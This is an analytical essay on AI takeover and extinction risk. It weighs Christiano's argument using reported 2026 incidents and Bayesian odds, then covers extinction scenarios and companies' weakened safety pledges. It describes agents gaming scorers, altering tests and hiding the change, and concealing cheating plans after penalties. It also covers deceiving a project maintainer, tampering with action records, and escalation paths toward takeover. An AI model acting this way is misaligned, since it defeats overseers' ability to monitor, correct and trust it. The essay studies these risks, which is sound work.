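Christiano has made this argument in some detail. He helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and later led AI safety work for the US government. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Developers train AI agents by reinforcement learning to get as much reward as they can.
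2. This could leave an agent pursuing something that merely went along with reward during training, such as a high score, instead of what its developers intended.
3. An agent with such an aim may undermine human control, seek power and resources, and cover its tracks.
4. Once AI systems do all the research on AI, algorithms could improve more in six months than they have in nearly a decade. That would make alignment harder and raise the cost of getting it wrong.
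5. If developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment, people will permanently lose control of it.

The incidents bear mainly on the claim that agents may undermine control. Christiano says they show this is "not just a theoretical possibility". They provide very little evidence about how fast AI research will speed up. So even if he is completely right about what happened at Hugging Face, no takeover would follow if AI stopped improving at about its present level.

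The careers charity 80,000 Hours republished his lectures with a summary. According to its *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that models sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by cheating more cleverly. He also argues that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The agents met an obstacle, pooled their efforts, gained access to more and more machines and tampered with the record of their actions. The main differences were that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

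Spider's Web's *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026), a Polish article about the lecture, describes how an agent that benefits from hiding a violation may later find that the monitoring system is in its way, and eventually that the person who can switch the agent off is too. The agent only has to pursue something that this person might prevent, and it need not hate them.

### How well the steps hold

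There is good evidence that agents pursue scores. The ExploitGym agents already had the answers but spent days trying to get a scorer to accept them, which is hard to explain unless passing was their goal. It is less clear whether training gave them a lasting drive towards high scores or the test made the score the most prominent goal. A lasting drive would also affect the model's behaviour in other kinds of work. OpenAI's models behaved far better when run with the set-up used in its products, so much of the behaviour seems to depend on the setting. Christiano's argument requires at least some of that behaviour to persist across settings.

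Suppose a model cheats on 100 tasks and the grader catches 90 of them. If penalties during training remove every kind of cheating that the grader can catch, the model still cheats on the other ten. Cheating has fallen by 90%, but the developer now sees none and may conclude that the problem is solved.

Some evidence suggests that models can hide misbehaviour after being corrected for it. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told the magazine Persuasion about users who caught a model altering the tests for its code. The model admitted the mistake, then altered the tests again and hid the change. These reports are anecdotal, but Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found something similar in a 2025 experiment. They penalised a model when its chain of thought revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. After enough of this training, the model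 still often cheated but no longer wrote down its plans.

Repairs can also cause new problems. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspects that training the agent to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent will read, caused this.

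However, penalties and other training do not always backfire. In Anthropic's simulated test, its newer models took severely harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 did. Models therefore learn to hide their cheating only sometimes, and nobody has measured how that frequency changes as models become more capable. Christiano's conclusion depends more on that trend than on any single example.

As for the missing elements, *That's Terrifying* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) quotes Christiano's prediction that future agents "may end up treating humans as another obstacle". *Sock puppets* (Field, 2026) reports his account of an agent that already has. In AISI's tests, the agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. He said it "ran into humans as an obstacle" and responded with lies and invented supporters. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes another case, in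 which OpenAI agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board and impersonated its administrator.

So this element was missing from the Hugging Face attack but did appear, in a limited form, in that summer's other incidents. The maintainer of the open-source project could reject the agent's code but could not switch the agent off. Deceiving someone who stands in the way is also weak evidence of a plan to seize power, since almost all con artists do it without one. An agent that deceived its own supervisors in order to keep running would be much closer to what Christiano fears. The closest case is the tampering with transcripts at OpenAI, but the agents seem to have been trying to deceive an automated scorer.

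The agents' limited goals matter more. An agent that pursues almost any task will sometimes find a person in its way, but it has no use for controlling a government if its only goal is to pass a test that ends tomorrow. Christiano told Patel that a similar incident involving a much later model, which he called GPT-10, could be hard for humanity to recover from. Zvi, who broadly agrees with him, describes how it might escalate: agents take over the grading process, then compromise the whole company so that nobody can undo it, then seek control outside the company to protect what they have. He suspects that many people doubt this part.

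Zvi also says the process could stop early. The agents might stop seeking further control once they get their reward, they might decide that going further is too risky, or people might notice in time. None of the incidents so far has shown an agent seeking control for its own sake or trying to keep it indefinitely. That could change as companies give agents tasks that last for months, because an agent with a long task has more reason to protect its position.

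### Whether the agents are capable enough

A takeover attempt requires more than a motive. *Spider's Web* points out that future agents would also have to hide their intentions for a long time, predict how their overseers would react, acquire resources and use real infrastructure, all without anyone isolating them or switching them off.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 came out in February, with advice from more than 100 independent experts. According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*, it concludes that current systems show early signs of some of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. It calls the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous".

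Each of those three things is uncertain for its own reasons. Experts have imagined many routes to a catastrophe, from manipulating governments into conflict to disrupting food and energy supplies, and they disagree about how likely each one is and when it might happen. Insurers can estimate the risk of house fires because thousands of houses burn every year, but there is no comparable record of AI takeovers. Christiano acknowledged to his audience that there is no reference class or quantitative model from which to derive a probability.

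The conclusion about capabilities predates the attack on Hugging Face. Agents have since broken into a company and kept up a joint effort for days, so "early signs" probably understates what they can do now. But hundreds of agents working together failed to find a general way to fool one automated scorer, which suggests they remain some distance from being able to overpower a government.

### What ordinary failures would explain

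Moody objects to the word "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures other important issues. It suggests a machine that has turned against its makers, when the recorded failures may involve only badly designed tests, weak barriers and software that did what its training rewarded.

Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* gives a more detailed version of this view, listing conditions that make unintended hacking more likely: the task is very hard or impossible, only the final answer counts, the agents have a wide range of tools, and the scoring doesn't penalise harm to others. ExploitGym largely met all of these conditions. Developers can change all of them, so the article recommends ordinary threat modelling, in which a security team works out what could go wrong and what to do about it.

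The motive was also narrow. Against Moloch, a newsletter, quotes an agent that recognised the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agent seems to have been copying its peers rather than pursuing a larger plan.

These points weaken the comparison with a takeover but do not invalidate it. Poor isolation explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them continued after recognising that the attack was out of bounds. The narrow motive also fits Christiano's account, which never required hostility. The magazine describes Hugging Face as a shortcut to a score, and Christiano worries about agents that treat anything useful as a shortcut. The two sides largely agree about why the agents did it, but disagree about whether such motives will stay fairly harmless when the agents are much more capable.

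The dangerous conditions may also be harder to avoid outside a test. A customer may unknowingly ask an agent to fix a fault that can't be fixed, leaving the agent with an impossible task and a wide range of tools.

A more hopeful argument, close to LeCun's comparison with turbojets, is that people can learn from failures and make repairs. This works if they notice the failures, survive them and correct the cause instead of the symptom. OpenAI did not correct the cause in early July, when it replaced a compromised service and continued testing. 80,000 Hours also warns against patching the symptoms of structural problems without solving them. However, OpenAI has since found a link to reinforcement learning, which is the kind of cause a lasting repair would have to address.

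### How far the incidents should move an estimate

Christiano told his audience that recent months had brought "roughly the things we might expect to see" shortly before something really bad. The strength of this evidence also depends on how likely the same incidents would be if control will hold, which this statement leaves out. The ordinary explanations for the incidents suggest that this probability is well above zero.

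For example, a ratio of 2 raises the probability of losing control from 5% (odds of 1 to 19) to 9.5% (odds of 2 to 19). The table uses a 90% probability that incidents like those of 2026 would happen if control is going to fail.

| Chance of such incidents if control will hold | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 0.1% | Starting from 5% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.2 | 0.12% | 5.9% | 23.1% |
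| 45% | 2 | 0.2% | 9.5% | 33.3% |
| 18% | 5 | 0.5% | 20.8% | 55.6% |

The lowest and highest starting points are close to the estimates of the sceptics and the concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, although that study asked about catastrophe rather than loss of control. Even if both groups accepted the incidents as strong evidence, with a ratio of 5, their estimates would still end up very far apart, at 0.5% and 55.6%.

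A ratio of 5 is hard to defend, because it implies that such incidents had at most a one in five chance of happening in a world where people keep control, even though companies were giving capable agents impossible tasks behind weak barriers. A ratio of 1.2 seems too low, because few people who expected ordinary security failures would also have predicted that agents would call an attack unethical and join it anyway. A ratio of about 2 looks reasonable, but this is a judgement, as no one can calculate the ratio from the records.

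Some commentators give the incidents more weight because people predicted them. Christiano (2023) discussed the danger three years earlier in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, and Zvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, called the findings "exactly what has been predicted", even more so than he had thought possible. A prediction deserves more credit than an explanation invented afterwards, but how strongly an event favours one view over its rival still depends on whether the rival also predicted it.

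The details surprised some experts on the risk too. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she had got badly wrong, starting with the scale of the attack.

The incidents' likelihood ratios can be multiplied together only if the incidents are independent. The attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's four break-ins make five incidents. If they were independent and each had a ratio of 2, the combined ratio would be 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32, which would raise a 5% estimate to 63%.

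But the incidents probably share a cause. Suppose the cause is that present training makes agents pursue a task past the limits people set. Suppose also that this is 80% likely to be true if control will eventually fail and 40% likely if it will hold. If it is true, each incident has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is false, none of them happens. The ratio for one incident is then:

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9) = 2

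For all five it is:

(0.8 × 0.9⁵) / (0.4 × 0.9⁵) = 2

The right estimate is still 9.5% after the other four incidents, because the first had already established the cause. In practice, a single incident leaves some doubt about its cause, so a few more help. But under these assumptions, no number of similar incidents can raise the ratio above 2. Evidence that the shared cause does not explain, such as an agent trying to stay in control after its task had ended, could raise it higher.

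### The first critical test

All of this evidence would have to be read differently if Yudkowsky and Soares are right. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to defeat them. When such a system misbehaves, people can switch it off, study it and retrain it. At some point, in their view, a system will be too powerful for anyone to do this, and the methods must then work the first time. In an earlier TED talk, Yudkowsky called it a large ask to solve an unprecedented engineering problem correctly "on the first critical try".

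An AI system faces a different kind of choice once its developers can no longer correct it, so its earlier good behavior does not show what it would do then. An employee who has never had access to the safe may be honest or may have lacked the opportunity to steal, and years of good conduct at the front desk will not show which. Similarly, an AI system whose aims differ from its developers' has a reason to behave well for as long as they can correct it.

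If behaviour before that point reveals nothing about behaviour after it, every present observation has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Neither the lower rate of harmful actions in Anthropic's newer models nor the attack on Hugging Face should then make people more or less worried about a takeover, and the case for expecting one would have to rest on theory alone.

Bad behaviour can be stronger evidence than good behaviour, but only if bad behaviour is unusual. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of happening in some period if control will fail and a 2% chance if it will hold. Seeing an attack raises the estimated probability of failure from 5% to 20.8%, while seeing none lowers it only to 4.6%. Now suppose the chances are 90% and 45%. Starting from the same 5%, an attack raises the estimate to 9.5%, but a period without one lowers it to about 0.9%. People who say that such attacks were bound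 to happen if the danger is real must therefore be willing to lower their estimate a lot when none happen.

The strict version of the argument seems too strong. Soares himself draws on today's models as evidence when he says that a model that hides its cheating in some sense knows what its users want. If developers train a superintelligence with roughly the methods they use now, evidence that those methods instil the wrong aims will remain relevant. The change may also be less abrupt than the argument assumes. The July agents had a real opportunity to take over part of a company's systems and took it, so people can learn something from what AIs do with smaller opportunities before the largest one arises.

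The weaker claim that good behaviour becomes less informative as systems become more capable still stands. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's point that models can already recognise tests and adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator seems to want. In Patel's interview *Ajeya Cotra* (2026), Cotra said the Hugging Face attack might be the clearest warning shot people ever get. If she is right, several quiet years could follow, either because developers had fixed the problem or because agents had become better at hiding it. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, written before the incidents, predicted confusing and ambiguous warning signs. That prediction is plausible but hard to disprove, since clear signs, ambiguous signs and silence can all seem consistent with the danger.

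### Whether anyone knows how to align a superintelligence

If tests on weaker systems can't settle the matter, developers need a method they have good reason to trust in advance. Hubinger and Marks both say Anthropic has none. Taken literally, the claim that no known method would work is hard to dispute, because nobody can demonstrate a method on a system that doesn't exist yet. It is more useful to ask how likely current methods are to work.

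The best evidence against current safety methods is that they fail in known ways on present models. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to satisfy a grader, and the grader misses things. Developers then rely on tests that models can recognise as tests, and on chains of thought that may not reflect the real reasons for an action. BetaKit reports Christiano's prediction that large parts of AI development will soon be "extremely hard" for people to follow. People would have to use AI systems to review other AI systems, and those systems might obscure what they are doing. The testimony also deserves some weight, because a company with a reliable method would have a strong commercial reason to announce it.

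The best evidence on the other side is how well the methods have worked so far. Some of it comes from Hubinger, who wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current language models were "pretty well aligned". He added that if he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus and a median human would want after extensive reflection, he would probably choose Claude. He wrote this eight months before the attack on Hugging Face and might judge the models less favourably now. Even so, developers would not get models that people compare favourably with the average person if they had no idea how to shape a model's behaviour.

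Christiano's position lies between these two. He told Patel that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Several approaches combined could still have better odds. If three methods each had a 40% chance of working and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. But if all three depended on people's ability to recognise bad behaviour, they would tend to fail together, and the chance might be barely above 40%.

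There is good evidence that nobody has an alignment method they can show to be reliable, but much weaker evidence for the forecast that alignment will fail. Christiano and Marks both describe the remaining hope as AI systems that work out how to align their successors. For that to succeed, the systems have to do the research honestly and people have to be able to tell whether it is right. METR found that models were weakest at work whose results a program cannot check, and much alignment research is of that kind.

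## Whether loss of control would mean human extinction

Nate Soares means extinction literally. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he describes "the last human drawing the last breath" and calls this the most likely outcome. Others who fear a loss of control expect an outcome short of extinction, or do not say what they expect. Proving that people will lose control of AI would not by itself prove that everyone will then die.

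Warnings often run together large-scale deaths, AI takeover, permanent disempowerment and extinction, although each can happen without the others.

AI could cause large-scale deaths without taking over. In September, Dario Amodei warned that large groups of AI agents might soon be able to seize control of the internet, perhaps within months. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), attacks on power grids, water and transport could then cost lives without ending humanity. People would still have their armies and could disconnect machines. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a disaster catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population but allows for eventual recovery. Even if everyone in that 10%, or 830 million people, died, about 7.5 billion would be left.

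An AI takeover might kill few people if resistance looked hopeless. A small group could permanently disempower everyone else by using AI systems that obeyed it. Extinction could also happen while AI remained under human control, if someone used it as a weapon against everybody.

Evidence for one outcome often has little bearing on another. The attack on Hugging Face shows that AI agents can break into computers. To take over, they would also have to defeat governments that were trying to stop them, and human disempowerment would be permanent only if nobody could ever reverse it. Humans would go extinct only if the AI had a reason to kill the last survivors or killed them as a side effect of its activities.

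### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, examined the last of these steps with an engineer and a mathematician in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse of civilisation as extinction.

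Extinction is much harder to cause than mass death, because a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. To leave only 8,000, it would have to kill all but one person in a million.

The team examined three kinds of threat:

- **Nuclear war.** They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads exploded, some people would probably survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter.
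- **Engineered pandemics.** They could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but they could not rule it out. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too.
- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** Ordinary climate change would leave some habitable places, even if only near the poles. Far more potent greenhouse gases could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team considered this a true extinction threat, but it was unclear to them how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

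The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND team's overall conclusion that extinction would not be plausible in any of these cases unless somebody intentionally sought it, and that even then they would face significant constraints. The team added that an attacker might combine several methods, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

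These findings are less reassuring than some accounts suggest. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) reports that the researchers could not rule out the extinction threats but thought they probably should. However, the researchers described the heating scenario as a potential falsification of their own hypothesis. The word "conclusively" also matters, because a risk can be serious even if no one can describe a conclusive case of it. The column quotes Vermeer calling extinction forecasts "prophecies" that depend on untestable assumptions, but he wrote in his own article that it is not absurd to say AI could kill everyone.

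### Catastrophe without extinction

Several critics accept that AI could kill many people but doubt that it could kill everyone. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030, although he thinks many other risks are real. *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that a month later Marcus warned that AI will cost human lives. The two positions are consistent, and the first leaves open whether AI could cause extinction after 2030.

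The AI researcher Toby Walsh takes a similar view in his ranking of five disaster scenarios, which Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* summarises. He thinks the remaining nuclear weapons could kill roughly half of humanity, mostly through famine and nuclear winter. He gives less weight to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to turn all matter into paperclips. Walsh argues that this confuses intelligence with power, since the AI would face planning rules, lawsuits and public anger long before it could remake the planet.

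Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, told CNN that designing a dangerous organism is a long way from producing and spreading one. He noted that laws and controls on supplies already stop most people who might try to make chemical weapons. He wants advocates of regulation to establish a chain of physical evidence instead of appealing to a superintelligence that nobody can understand.

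Soares replies that the details don't matter, because a superintelligence would find methods that people cannot imagine. Similarly, we can predict that the best chess program will beat an amateur without being able to predict its moves. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands an exact plan, but chess has known rules, and the program starts with a full set of pieces. Nobody knows how far intelligence alone could get an AI that started with no factories and needed time for experiments and construction.

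The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, has a stronger reply in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It argues that Vermeer's team analysed the wrong sequence of events. To take control, an AI would only have to break people's ability to resist, not kill everyone. It could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

This makes a large difference to the four things that Vermeer's team thought an AI would need. The last column below applies their list to a situation they did not analyse:

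| What the AI would need | While people are in control | After a lasting takeover |
|---|---|---|
| An aim of causing extinction | Needed | Not needed if its other projects would make the Earth uninhabitable |
| Control of key physical systems, such as weapons or factories | It would have to gain this against resistance | It would already have much of this |
| The ability to keep running without people to maintain it | Needed | Still needed |
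| The ability to persuade or deceive people, to get help and avoid detection | Needed | Mostly not needed, because people could no longer stop it |

Walsh's planning rules and Xing's supply controls also belong to the middle column, since they work only while people can enforce them.

The nonprofit illustrates its argument with the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, after which the Netherlands surrendered. The bombing killed about 1,150 people in a country of nine million, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants. At the same ratio, a takeover of the whole world would kill about a million people.

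The example shows that conquest can require far fewer deaths than extermination, but it is a poor guide to how easily an AI could conquer anyone. Germany had already been fighting on Dutch soil for several days and had soldiers to occupy the country, whereas an AI would need robots or a great many cooperative people. The aftermath also supports both sides, since the occupiers murdered about three quarters of the country's Jews while most other inhabitants survived. What happened to people after the surrender depended largely on what the occupiers wanted, and the same would be true after an AI takeover.

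### Why an AI in control might kill everyone

Soares mainly argues that AIs could cause human extinction through indifference, just as builders who pour concrete over an ants' nest usually have nothing against the ants. If the AIs had any goal that more computers would help them achieve, and no reason to preserve a habitat for people, he expects they would turn the world into something people cannot survive.

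In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that keeps expanding its industry until heat becomes the limit. A rough calculation shows how this could be fatal. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Suppose AI-run industry started at 20 terawatts, drew its power from a source such as nuclear fusion, and doubled in size every year. After 12.6 years it would release:

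20 × 2^12.6 ≈ 124,000 terawatts

The Earth would then have to shed about twice as much heat as it does today, which would make it roughly 50°C hotter on average. No one would have to aim at extinction for this to happen, whereas RAND's researchers found that someone would have to in their three scenarios. However, the calculation assumes extraordinarily fast growth and an industry that stays on Earth.

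Conflict over resources is a second reason. People occupy land and use energy and materials that an AI could put to other purposes, and they would probably fight to keep them. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project, ends this way. According to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, the scenario's superintelligent systems first marginalise people and then, in the mid-2030s, exterminate them as an inconvenience.

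Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI would have a reason to remove a possible source of rivals, because people who had built one superintelligence could build another with different goals. The AI could prevent this by stopping people from building computers, either by killing everyone or by taking over the chip factories. The argument for extinction therefore depends on killing everyone being more certain to work or taking fewer resources.

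### Why it might spare people

The most common argument that humans would survive is that sparing them would use very little of an AI's resources. The Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light. An AI that had spread through the solar system could let that light reach the Earth and still have nearly all of the Sun's energy available.

In a 2023 exchange with Soares on the forum LessWrong, Christiano argued that even a very slight concern for people could be enough for an AI to spare them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research makes a similar argument in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), though he still expects a takeover could kill a great many people.

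Yudkowsky answered the argument from low cost in a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He used the example of Bernard Arnault, a businessman with about $170 billion. The same fraction of his fortune would be:

$170 billion × 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ $77

Yudkowsky compares expecting an AI to spare humanity to expecting the billionaire Bernard Arnault to give a stranger $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but the stranger should not count on getting it. Yudkowsky is right that being able to afford a gift is not a reason to give it. But if Arnault cared even slightly about the stranger, that could be enough for him to give such a small amount. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether an AI would care about people at all.

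An AI that escaped human control might still care slightly about people, since developers train models on human writing and reward them for answers that people like. Soares doubts that people would recognise such concern as kindness. Hindustan Times mentions speculation that AI systems might keep people as pets or bioengineer them into something new. Humanity would not be extinct in the first case, and arguably not in the second, but both would be existential catastrophes.

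An AI would also give up more by sparing people at the beginning. While it was still taking control, people could fight back, and all of its factories would be on the same planet as them. An AI that cared slightly about people might not spare them during the takeover, even if the same concern would be enough to protect them a century later.

People might also bargain for their survival. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib propose letting AI systems own property and make contracts, so that they would gain more from trade than from conflict. This could work while people have something to offer, such as keeping data centres running. It is mainly a way to prevent a takeover and would be much weaker after one.

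According to economists' principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. This does not remove the problem, because the weaker party may still not earn enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after tractors and lorries arrived, but the United States went from more than 25 million horses and mules around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960, because most were no longer worth their feed. Many horses are alive today because people like them, so their survival again depends more on human concern than on bargaining.

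For now, people have considerable leverage, because power stations and chip factories can't run for long without human workers. An AI that killed everyone would soon shut down too. Soares expects this to change once robots can build energy infrastructure, factories and more robots. The CNN report points out that Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own dates for selling humanoid robots, which are much easier to build than robots that build one another. Extinction by 2030 through an AI takeover would therefore probably require very rapid progress in robotics as well as in software, or an AI that could make people keep working for it in the meantime. This objection is much weaker for later dates.

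### Sudden and gradual routes

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe. In the *decisive* route, an abrupt event, such as a superintelligence escaping control, causes extinction or an irreversible collapse. In the *accumulative* route, smaller harms build up and weaken society until a shock it could once have survived destroys it.

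Her example of the second route combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. These harms can make one another worse. For instance, if people no longer believed official announcements, many would ignore emergency instructions after a cyberattack on the power grid, making recovery harder. Walsh considers a slow breakdown of this general kind the most probable of his five scenarios.

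In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a different slow route that need not involve a collapse. They observe that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI filled these roles more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to serve human interests. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, would depend less on its citizens' consent, much as some oil-rich governments do today.

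This could happen without any AI system rebelling. A company that kept human staff while its rivals automated would lose customers, and a country that held back might fall behind its neighbours. Changes in one area would also spread to others, since companies made rich by AI could use their money to influence laws and public opinion. David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the Los Angeles Times that people already delegate to AI decisions about whom to kill in war, and that they hand over more power as AI automates more of the economy.

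Gradual disempowerment may be avoidable, because citizens could vote to tax AI companies and share the proceeds while they still have the power to do so. Norway has been rich in oil for decades and is still a democracy, partly because its institutions were strong before the oil money arrived. But oil did not replace most of Norway's workers, and countries competing over AI might find it harder to show the same restraint.

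Gradual disempowerment would not necessarily lead to extinction either, since people could remain comfortable but powerless for centuries. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, one of the paper's co-authors writes that humanity could be completely disempowered and go extinct either quickly or gradually. Gradual extinction would require a further step, such as AI-run businesses outbidding people for the land and energy they need to stay alive.

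The two routes would look very different to someone living through them. Before a sudden takeover, life might seem normal apart from some hacking and unexplained network activity. Communications, banks and power supplies might then fail together within days.

A gradual loss of power might happen without any single alarming event. Economic growth could be high, medicines could improve and elections could continue. The signs would be slower changes: a shrinking share of national income going to wages, governments relying less on taxes from workers, and officials approving AI recommendations that they cannot check. A practical test is whether people could still reverse the change. A hospital that has automated its appointments can hire receptionists again within months, but a country where nobody remembers how to run the power grid would find it much harder to take back control.

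Gradual automation could also make a sudden takeover more deadly. Running without human maintainers is one of the hardest of RAND's four requirements for an AI to meet today. Companies could make this possible by automating power stations, mines and factories one at a time for ordinary commercial reasons.

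## The claim that companies and governments are unprepared

Preventing a loss of control is the job of the companies that build AI and the governments that could restrain them. Coxon accused two of the companies of acting irresponsibly. The Korea Times says governments are struggling to keep up with the technology and are passing a patchwork of sometimes conflicting laws.

"Unprepared" is too vague to check as it stands. People who use the word usually have at least one of five complaints in mind, and each can be compared with a different record:

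| Complaint | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies weaken or miss their own safety commitments | A published promise that the company later broke or loosened | The same promise still in force, kept at some cost |
| Competition punishes caution | A company that held back and lost customers, staff or investors to rivals | Delays that cost little, or that rivals copied |
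| Companies disclose incidents late | Dates showing that a company knew for weeks before it told the victim | Notice within days of discovery |
| Outsiders cannot verify safety statements | Reviewers who must rely on what companies choose to show them | Inspectors who can see internal records and publish what they find |
| The law does not reach the risk | A dangerous activity that no law covers, or a law without penalties | An authority that can examine a model and stop its use |

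### Promises that companies rewrote

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the industry's best-known safety promise, in 2023. The policy set out which protections the company would need at each level of AI capability. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, it also committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

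Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections, but it turned some of the more demanding ones, such as security that could stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry. In the July 2026 version of the policy, it writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

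People disagree about whether rewriting a promise counts as breaking it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic employee, points out that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but concedes that readers could easily have thought the policy was binding. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with announcing the change in advance, but argues that people had relied on the promises and will find it harder to trust the next ones. Both points seem right. Anthropic had left itself a way out, so its promise was weaker than many people thought.

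The change already matters. One threshold in the policy is a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from AI doing the research. METR's figure of 1.97, from one of Anthropic's indicators, is close to a doubling, but the policy also requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. Anthropic recommends that a developer past this threshold make a strong case that neither a leading state nor an insider, including its own chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Under the old pledge, a company without the required protections would have had to pause. Anthropic now promises to keep and analyse logs of its critical development work and to publish a risk report that at least one outside expert reviews.

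OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The complaint that companies loosen their commitments is therefore well supported.

Companies do meet some of their goals. In February, Anthropic gave itself until January 2027 to build a system that could find ways around its biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic finished in October. However, Anthropic judged its own success, and the goal concerns people misusing a model, which has little to do with controlling an AI agent.

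### Two attempts to score the companies

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies on topics such as safety testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) and applied them to the 16 companies that had signed by 2024. A company got a point only if it had itself published enough evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, agreed on 76% of them and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

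The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. A missing point does not prove that a company broke a commitment, because most of the commitments did not require it to publish anything, and it may have done the work without disclosing it.

This matters most for the commitment to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. Of the 16 companies, eleven scored zero, two earned one of the three available points, and three earned two. That makes 8 points out of 48, which supports the 17% average in Wang and colleagues' summary rather than the 22.9% in their results. Companies have good reasons to keep security details secret, but the five that scored points found something they could safely publish.

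High scores can be misleading too. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated images and audio, partly because those whose models produce neither passed automatically. The White House had also not set up a system for checking whether companies kept the commitments.

The *AI Safety Index* is broader and more recent. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies. Seven experts then graded the companies from A to F in up to six areas, depending on their expertise. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

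| Company | Overall | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F |
| xAI | F | F |
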